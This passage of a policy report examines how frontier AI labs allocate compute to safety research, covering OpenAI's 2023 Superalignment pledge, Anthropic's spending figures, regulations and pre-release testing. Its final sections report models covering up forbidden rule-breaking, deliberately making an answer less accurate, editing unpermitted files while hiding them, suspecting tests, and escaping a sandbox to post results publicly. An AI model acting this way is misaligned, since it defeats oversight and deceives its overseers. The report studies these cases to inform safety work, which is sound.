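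OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The article connects the clause to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly. Before changing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

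Google DeepMind's framework describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopted them. This reasoning fits the security of model weights, because a thief can steal from the least protected lab, but is weaker for safety research. A lab that learns how to detect deception in its own models benefits even if no other lab does the work, and it can publish what it finds.

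If a reserve had a clause like OpenAI's, the lab would at least have to announce any cut to the safety share. Under Anthropic's current approach, managers could reduce the compute for alignment research without changing the policy.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

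The Code's chapter on safety and security includes a measure on the "allocation of appropriate resources". A company's management must oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources, which include staff, money, access to information and compute, must be appropriate to the risks the company's models pose. An appendix to the Code also calls for adequate compute, staff and model access for the teams that test models. No company framework covers compute, staff and access together in this way.

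The measure still falls well short of a reserve. It protects the people who manage risks, who might not include researchers working on long-term alignment problems. It applies to every model with systemic risk, so crossing a capability threshold does not trigger it. It also sets no minimum. Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab, which uses 4 percent of its compute for research that hardly advances capabilities, could call that share appropriate, and a regulator would have no required figure to cite in response.

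The level of resources that counts as appropriate should change as the risks grow. If a lab tells its shareholders that AI may soon double the pace of its research, the European Commission could reasonably ask whether last year's resources are still enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, so a company could try to show that it meets its legal duties another way.

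### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards, how it manages risks from using models internally, and the internal governance that ensures these practices are followed. The law leaves the content largely to the company and does not require it to spend anything on safety research. Its one provision on compute concerns CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that could serve outside researchers but has no claim on a lab's own chips.

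SB 53 could nonetheless give legal force to a reserve a lab had chosen to adopt. Developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A lab that wrote a 5 percent safety floor into its California framework would break the law by ignoring it. The lab could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also tiny compared with the value of the compute, since 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 spending on compute for research and development would be about $400 million.

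A promise in a lab's best-known policy may not be legally binding. Anthropic, for example, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. For a reserve to have legal force, a lab would have to include it in its compliance documents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Under both states' laws, labs decide how to divide their compute.

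Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could check whether a safety team received the compute it was promised, so that the lab's managers were not the only ones checking. But they could do this only if the lab had committed to a specific share, which the law does not require.

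The federal government has not filled the gap. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, sets no compute for safety research.

| Framework or law | Threshold | Resource promised | Amount | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None for resources | Resources to carry out the commitments | "Sufficient" | None |
| Anthropic: officer's duty | None; applies at all times | Resources to carry out the policy | "Sufficient" | Internal oversight, with yearly outside review of procedures |
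| Anthropic: automated research | AI replaces research staff or doubles the rate of progress | Resources for security projects | Not stated | Public reporting on goals |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels, including for self-improvement | None; safeguards instead | None | OpenAI holds back or halts the model |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, including for AI research | None; security and safety cases instead | None | Internal review |
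| Amazon and Microsoft | Dangerous capabilities, including automated research or advanced autonomy | None; safeguards instead | None | Company withholds the model or pauses work |
| Meta and xAI | Risk levels or limits on model behaviour, with none for automated research in 2025 | None; safeguards instead | None | Company decides |
| EU Code of Practice | Any model with systemic risk | Staff, money, information and compute for those managing risk | "Appropriate" | Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |
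| California SB 53 | Chosen by the developer | None, unless its framework adds one | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Chosen by the developer | None | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | None for resources | None | None | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | None for resources | No compute for safety research | None | None for a reserve |

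## What labs now spend on safety research

Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" are hard to apply without knowing what labs already spend on safety. The best available figure comes from Anthropic, which estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July 2026. That is probably about 4 percent of the company's total compute, so a 25 percent floor would require increasing that share roughly sixfold.

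### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on September 17. Anthropic wants labs to report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute, and it published its own numbers for all three. The compute figures cover July 13 to 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic plans to update its metrics regularly.

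Anthropic had no ready-made accounts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that Anthropic's estimate relies on best-effort labels for the work done that week. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic therefore calls the 6 percent estimate conservative.

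One week is a small sample. A large training run can lower safety's share of compute even if the safety teams keep all their chips. Anthropic also moved staff into safety teams in the autumn, after that week, so the share may have risen since. The company expects its numbers to change if labs agree to slow down, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

About 12 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research went to safety, twice the share for its research compute overall. Safety's share of the remaining research compute must therefore have been below 6 percent. One possible reason is that the largest training runs use a great deal of compute but are not the kind of work agents lead. If so, safety's share could rise as agents take over more research, even if managers do not decide to favour safety. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work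 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

News reports did not always make clear which total safety's share was measured against. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* put the share at 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources", which a reader could easily take to mean all its compute.

Compute figures also leave out some of what a lab spends on safety. Anthropic warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A team trying to understand a model's internal workings might use little compute but spend a lot on salaries. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it has also held back releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep pace. The 6 percent figure does not include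 the revenue it gave up by doing so.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

On October 26, Anthropic filed the registration statement that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The filing has much better figures for total compute than for safety. The spending figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which made its own estimates for free access and for training, research and internal use.

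| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |

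If research takes 66 percent of compute and safety takes 6 percent of that, safety's share of the total is:

0.06 × 0.66 = 4 percent

The result is approximate because it combines data from one week in July with spending in the six months before, and because "internal use" includes staff using Claude for work other than research. Still, it is close to what others have had to assume, which is 4 percent in Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab and 5 percent in Gan's model.

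No one can confirm the estimate from the accounts because they have no separate entry for safety. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans and assesses that pool in total rather than by individual workload. This makes commercial sense because the company can move chips between research and customers as demand changes, but it also means a safety team cannot use a budget line to show that its share has fallen. Anthropic would have to start recording how much compute each kind of work uses before it could promise safety a fixed share.

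### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

It is not clear that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published a comparable figure. In September, Anthropic was still suggesting that other labs could publish one, and it acknowledged that there was no standard method. OpenAI announced regular disclosures that week, but Soni describes them as reports on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety over four years, but the pledge does not show what the company actually spends.

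Outside estimates separate research from other uses of compute but don't break it down further. Gan collects several from Epoch AI, which put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. The Anthropic estimate is consistent with the company's accounts, which show that at least 62 percent of its compute spending that year went to uses other than serving paying customers.

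These shares can change quickly, and in different directions at different labs. While research's share was falling at OpenAI, the part of Anthropic's spending that did not serve paying customers rose from at least 62 percent in 2025 to at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. If a lab promised safety a fixed percentage of its research compute, safety's share of total compute would rise and fall with research's share. If OpenAI had given safety 6 percent of its research compute in both years, safety's share of its total compute would have fallen from 4.5 percent to 3 percent.

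### Counting publications instead

Researchers outside the labs can count publications more easily than they can count chips. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classed each item as safety or not and fitted a trend for each company up to the end of 2025.

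The share of publications on safety fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap, so the companies can't be ranked with confidence. Finke suggests that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while its product teams began to publish more.

More fundamentally, the count largely misses the research that most improves labs' best models, because labs seldom publish it. A lab that kept more of its capability research secret would appear to care more about safety, even if it halved its safety teams' compute. When a version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* was posted for discussion, readers found other distortions. The count left out posts that appeared only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which lowered the company's safety share. Google DeepMind's share looks low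 partly because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models.

Finke also counts every publication equally, so a short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. Finke admits that this is the analysis's biggest fault. Weighting by the number of authors, as Finke proposes, would better reflect staff time but would still not measure compute. The trends are too weak a basis for setting a reserve, and they are hard to match to any particular share of chips.

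### What a reserve would cost

Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A 25 percent safety floor would have reserved $1.39 billion of that, which is as much as the company spent in the same quarter of 2025 on all its compute and infrastructure, including training runs and serving Claude's customers.

The same growth makes the loss look smaller from another angle. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months over that year. At that rate, the 75 percent left for other uses would grow back to the size of the original total in about two and a half months:

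0.75 × 2^(t/6) = 1, so t = 2.5 months

Gan treats this as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and spending is not the same as physical computing power. The reserve would also keep taking a quarter of everything the company added, so other uses would stay about two and a half months behind where they would have been without it.

Promises with similar percentages can cost very different amounts. The table applies several rules to Anthropic's second-quarter spending, assuming that research made up 66 percent of that spending, as it did over the half-year.

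| Share for safety | Cost in the quarter | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of research compute | $180 million | 3% |
| 6% of research compute, as in July | $220 million | 4% |
| 5% of all compute | $280 million | 5% |
| 25% of research compute | $920 million | 17% |
| One third of research compute | $1.23 billion | 22% |
| 25% of all compute | $1.39 billion | 25% |

Anthropic already spends at least 5 percent of its research compute on safety, but probably less than 5 percent of its total compute. The shortfall is only about $60 million a quarter. A pilot at the AI Futures Project's starting level of 5 percent would therefore change little at Anthropic, though it would give the company a reason to start keeping proper records. The one-third rule that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed applies to the whole research budget, so a lab could meet part of it by spending on salaries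 instead of chips.

Moving from today's share to 25 percent of all compute would take another 21 percentage points, or about $1.17 billion a quarter. Buying that much extra compute would cost Anthropic more than its operating profit for the quarter, which was close to $1 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The company also could not easily buy so much at short notice. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its current capacity to purchases made 12 to 18 months in advance, and that short-term compute usually costs more per unit.

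A reserve would more likely come out of compute that Anthropic already has. Serving paying customers takes at most 27 percent of that compute, so taking all 21 percentage points from them would cut their share by more than three quarters. In the first half of the year, each dollar spent serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue on average. The revenue lost per dollar cut might be smaller, because a lab would cut its least valuable work first and could raise prices for the rest, but it would still be very large.

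Capability research could give up the 21 points more easily. Its share, counting internal use, would fall from about 62 percent to 41 percent, a cut of about a third. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress at any given date and level of capability would be about a fifth slower. Anthropic's leaders might still consider this a large sacrifice. The company says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, and Gan infers that it turns away customers to keep chips for research. If so, it values using those chips for research more than the revenue they would bring in.

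The accounts do not quite settle whether the compute for a small reserve should come from capability research. Gan argues that it should if more than 64 percent of a lab's compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and takes Anthropic's 73 percent as a sign that it is above that threshold. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research. Excluding free users and safety research leaves at least 62 percent, which could be above or below the threshold. The question matters less for a floor as large as 25 percent, because taking it all from customers would leave them less than a quarter of the compute they use now.

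A fixed percentage of compute promised now would also cost much more later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. A 25% share of that would be about $26 billion a year, compared with $5.6 billion at the second-quarter rate of spending. Most of these contracts are hard to cancel, so the company would probably have the chips. It is less certain that its safety teams could use them well, because few people can judge their research.

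### What counts as compute, and as safety

A reserve measured in dollars may not give safety researchers the same computing power as one measured in chips. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and pays different prices for them. It could meet a dollar target with expensive short-term capacity and supply less computing power than the target suggests. A target in chip-hours would also be flawed, because an hour on an old chip would count as much as an hour on a new one. Larsen and Dean would convert all hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and have labs publish the conversion rates.

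The definition of safety research could change the result even more. A project mostly about safety that also helps capabilities a little could count as safety under Anthropic's rule but not under Larsen and Dean's. Their stricter rule would probably put Anthropic's share below 6 percent. A looser rule that counted evenly mixed work as safety would raise the share, but Anthropic's published percentages do not show by how much.

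Monitoring raises a similar problem. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab, non-capability research and misuse classifiers take 4 percent of compute each. The lab fails a 5 percent floor if only the research counts, but reaches 8 percent and passes, without reallocating any compute, if the classifiers count too. The classifiers make the lab's products safer, but they do little to help anyone understand the next model, and the lab would probably run them anyway because it needs them to serve customers. Before setting a floor for safety research, a lab should therefore publish its current share under the same definition, with monitoring listed separately.

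## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI's pledge is the best-documented case of a frontier lab promising compute to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, but it did not publish how much such research already used or exactly which work would count. Ten months later, OpenAI had disbanded the team at the centre of the promise, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to that share.

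### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The post announced a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to do this. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

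The team needed the compute for its plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that the system was trustworthy, and then run it on vast numbers of chips. In an interview later that month with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people. He doubted it would ever have more than 100, because he expected AI to do most of the work.

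Filan also asked why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike said the share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but a much larger one would have made people doubt that the company could keep its promise and still train frontier models. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined.

Leike explained that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered, but not compute it ordered later. When Filan asked whether the team would get the same proportion of new compute, Leike said that depended on how things went. He said the team might need less than it had been promised, or it might have to ask for more.

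The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured "over the next four years", so a reader could think the pledge included future chips.

The post was also unclear about who would get the compute. At the top, OpenAI introduced the new team and dedicated the compute to "this effort". Later, it dedicated the compute to solving superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

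### Why "to date" mattered

Suppose OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its July 2023 stock of compute and keep it for safety for four years. Counting in years of running that whole stock, the promise comes to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the stock doubles every year, the total compute OpenAI uses over the period is

∫₀⁴ 2^t dt = (2⁴ − 1)/ln 2 = 21.6

and safety's share is 0.8/21.6, or about 3.7 percent. If the stock doubles every six months, the total is

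∫₀⁴ 4^t dt = (4⁴ − 1)/ln 4 = 184

and the share is about 0.4 percent. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate throughout, the share would be 1.1 percent. Counting chips on order raises these figures, but if the orders were as large as the stock already in use, the shares would at most double.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing a source familiar with the team's work, that nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows how much each version would have been worth. The ranges in the last column run from doubling every six months to doubling every year.

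| Reading of the pledge | Share of four years' compute, doubling yearly | Share of four years' compute, doubling every six months | Share of the first year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 stock every year | 3.7% | 0.4% | 9 to 14% |
| 5% of that stock every year | 0.9% | 0.1% | 2.3 to 3.5% |
| 2% of that stock for three years, then 14% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.9 to 1.4% |

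Under the last reading, the 14 percent due in the fourth year would take no more than about 1.2 percent of the compute OpenAI used that year. A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of a growing lab's total the longer the lab waits to hand it over, so OpenAI had a reason to leave most of it until the end, even though a team with a four-year deadline needed it much sooner.

### What the team received

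About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

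In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the same problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, rather than the pledged 20 percent. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, quotes a researcher on the team who told the magazine that most of the team's compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The complaint relies on the New Yorker for this account, so it is not separate evidence, and it misdates the pledge to 2022.

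The 1 to 2 percent may refer to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to the larger amount it had later. Either way, the team got far less than continuous use of a fifth of the July 2023 stock, which would have been 9 to 14 percent of the first year's compute. It also got less than the 3 percent in Greenblatt's Plan D, which assumes that a lab's leaders barely care about misalignment. Of the readings in the table, only the one that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year fits the 1 to 2 percent figure.

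Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources. Some feared losing their jobs or their shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Leike, however, complained publicly after resigning, writing on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. His statement and two separate investigations that support it make it very likely that the team was short of compute, though the exact share of compute it received is much less certain.

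### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. Most of the staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several others left the board. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted taking part, but he never came back to work. Kahn's sources say that Sutskever had no role in directing the team after that, and that nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over compute.

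Sutskever and Leike both announced their departures in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. But Leike said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

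OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left by August.

OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, sees a possible case for this but also thinks critics have good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training the next model may find it easier to study that model. But once the team was gone, no group inside OpenAI had an obvious claim to the promised compute. The promise also became harder for outsiders to check, because they could no longer ask what one team had received.

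### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not honour the commitment, what percentage it was providing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Kwon added that OpenAI had always intended it to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. That part of the reply gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had provided.

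Altman gave a similar account in an August 1 post on X, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Over 13 months, the company's descriptions of the promise had changed in several ways.

| Source | Compute covered | Period | Who or what would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, mainly through the new team |
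| Leike's interview, July 2023 | Compute in use or on order | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" | Safety work across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety work across the company |

OpenAI is right that it never promised all the compute to a single team. In its 2023 announcement, it said that many teams would contribute to the alignment of superintelligence. But it described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias, as existing work that the new team's research would add to. Counting that work toward the 20 percent is a very loose reading of the original promise.

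Kwon's version also makes the promise much easier to keep. Anthropic uses roughly 4 percent of its compute for safety research. If OpenAI did the same for four years, safety research would receive more than a fifth of the company's July 2023 stock even if that stock had doubled yearly, and several times more if it had tripled yearly. OpenAI may therefore be keeping the promise as Kwon described it without having done anything unusual. Kahn's sources could say how much compute one team received, but not how much safety research received across the company. Altman's version would be far harder to keep if he meant 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute, as a literal reader might assume.

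The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver most of the compute near the end. But Altman's more recent comments do not suggest much enthusiasm for the original plan. According to Tech Brew, he said in the New Yorker's article that he does not feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety work. He added that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

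OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed that labs be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. It did not propose reserving a share of compute for safety. It said that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's leaders are evidently willing to give up some progress for safety when they see an urgent reason, but the 2023 pledge was supposed to provide compute for a problem that was not yet urgent.

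### Why the team did not get its compute

The team may not have been ready to use that much compute. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to use it well, and might not need all of it. Twenty-five people could hardly have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips immediately, so a slow start would have been reasonable. But this does not explain why executives kept refusing requests for more when the team was so far below its promised share.

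The pledge's vague terms made those refusals easier to defend. OpenAI had never set a schedule, so nobody could point to a date by which it had broken the pledge. But vagueness cannot fully explain the refusals, because executives could just as easily have interpreted the pledge in a way that gave the team more compute.

Competition for chips is a more convincing reason. According to the Florida complaint, the team's researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. It also quotes an email in which Leike told the board that OpenAI put product and revenue first, capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. Leike was not a neutral observer, and there are no figures showing who got the chips that the team was refused. Some may have gone to capability research instead of products, since the executive who delivered the refusals ran research.

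Kahn's sources disagree about how much the board crisis mattered. Five said the team's problems with compute got worse after the crisis, while one said they had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly right if the team was always short of compute and got even less once Sutskever had gone. If the shortage began in the summer of 2023, OpenAI was already failing to keep its pledge while one of the team's leaders was chief scientist and sat on the board. The crisis would then explain why the team collapsed, but not why OpenAI had failed to give it the compute before then.

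In either case, the team had to rely on Sutskever's influence, which a promise of compute should have made unnecessary. The executives who divided the chips also decided, in effect, whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Only the board was above them, and it had little power over Altman after failing to remove him. Outsiders did not learn of the shortage until the team had broken up. Less than two weeks after the break-up, Altman said he would lead a new safety group himself (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). According to Engadget, this raised concerns that the company was policing itself.

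The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's leaders valued other uses of the chips more, and nobody could make them keep the promise. The board crisis and the vague wording made the promise easier to break. A precise promise might have embarrassed the company sooner, but the same executives would still have controlled the chips.

### A promise without a threshold

OpenAI's pledge applied from the day the company announced it, so it tests whether a lab will hand over promised resources, but not whether the lab will admit that a model has crossed a threshold and activate a reserve.

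A conditional reserve might be easier to keep in some ways. OpenAI promised compute that it already had or had ordered, and other teams wanted those chips immediately. A lab that makes a conditional promise has time to plan for having less compute for other work and to buy extra capacity. Its leaders might also take the danger more seriously once they had a model that could automate AI research. In 2023, most people still thought superintelligence was distant, and OpenAI itself said only that it could arrive that decade.

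But the chips would also be worth more to the lab at the threshold than they were to OpenAI in 2023. The lab could delay handing them over by disputing whether it had reached the threshold, though OpenAI's executives delayed without any such dispute.

One failed pledge cannot show how often labs break such promises, especially when a fight over control of the company broke out partway through. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to use 1 percent of its compute for elicitation did not last either, but Anthropic replaced it openly and gave a reason. No one can know what the Superalignment team would have received without OpenAI's pledge. The public promise may have helped the team recruit researchers or obtain even the small share it got, but it did not protect the team's compute from the next quarterly budget.

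## Early access to checkpoints and the staff to use it

OpenAI's 2023 pledge concerned compute, but a safety team also needs access to the new model early enough to influence what the lab does with it. Waiting until release is late, because labs usually use a model internally first, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes for its frontier models. Early access can mean getting a model before customers do, before the lab's own engineers do, or while it is still in training.

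### What an unfinished model can show

Labs usually train finished models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers learn little about whether it can, and a user who finds a jailbreak may get the answer anyway. Labs therefore make "helpful-only" versions, which answer even harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts tried their own biological scenarios on such a version and judged how much it would help a novice.

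A checkpoint from partway through training can show faults that later training removes or conceals. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited group of users in April 2026. Earlier versions occasionally broke rules and tried to hide it. One used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. In another case, the model edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's change history. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns linked to concealment, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

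Such behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final model. Training may have removed the fault, or the final model may hide it better. Researchers with access to both the earlier and final versions can compare the models' internal activity in the same situations, while a team with only the final model might not know what to look for. Good behaviour in tests can't show which explanation is right, because the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

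Testing a checkpoint does not replace testing the finished model, because later training can add abilities as well as remove faults. Testers also need access suited to what they are testing. OpenAI let several outside groups read its models' written reasoning, which helped them spot deliberate underperformance that the answers alone might not have revealed. Studying a model's internal activity requires even deeper access.

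### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers of the newer o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

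The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, researchers train a model further on specialised data to see how much it could help with misuse, such as making a biological weapon. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires the tests that involve further training.

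Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that automation is reasonable for tests that produce a score. It is less suited to finding failures that appear only during long stretches of real work. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered such failures in 2026 after their own tests had missed them.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. But it kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks at once. The checks included replaying a week of real requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders then allowed wider internal use.

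The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It says that its automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, that a small group could not try enough kinds of task, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

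The worst behaviour was also very rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, while Anthropic's standard automated audit consists of 2,300 sessions. Even at a rate of one in a million, the expected number of cover-ups in an audit would be

2,300 × 0.000001 = 0.0023

which gives the audit roughly a 0.2 percent chance of catching one. A 95 percent chance would require about three million sessions. The audit deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour, so its real chances are better than this, but a few more days of the same tests would probably not have made up the difference.

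*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post the results of one task only to Slack, their workplace chat system, but the task's own instructions said to post them on the public site GitHub. The model tried to do so and was blocked by its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then restored limited access.

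OpenAI has since adopted a review before internal use as well. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff can run it as a coding agent. Even with these steps, OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after concluding on August 7 that it might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

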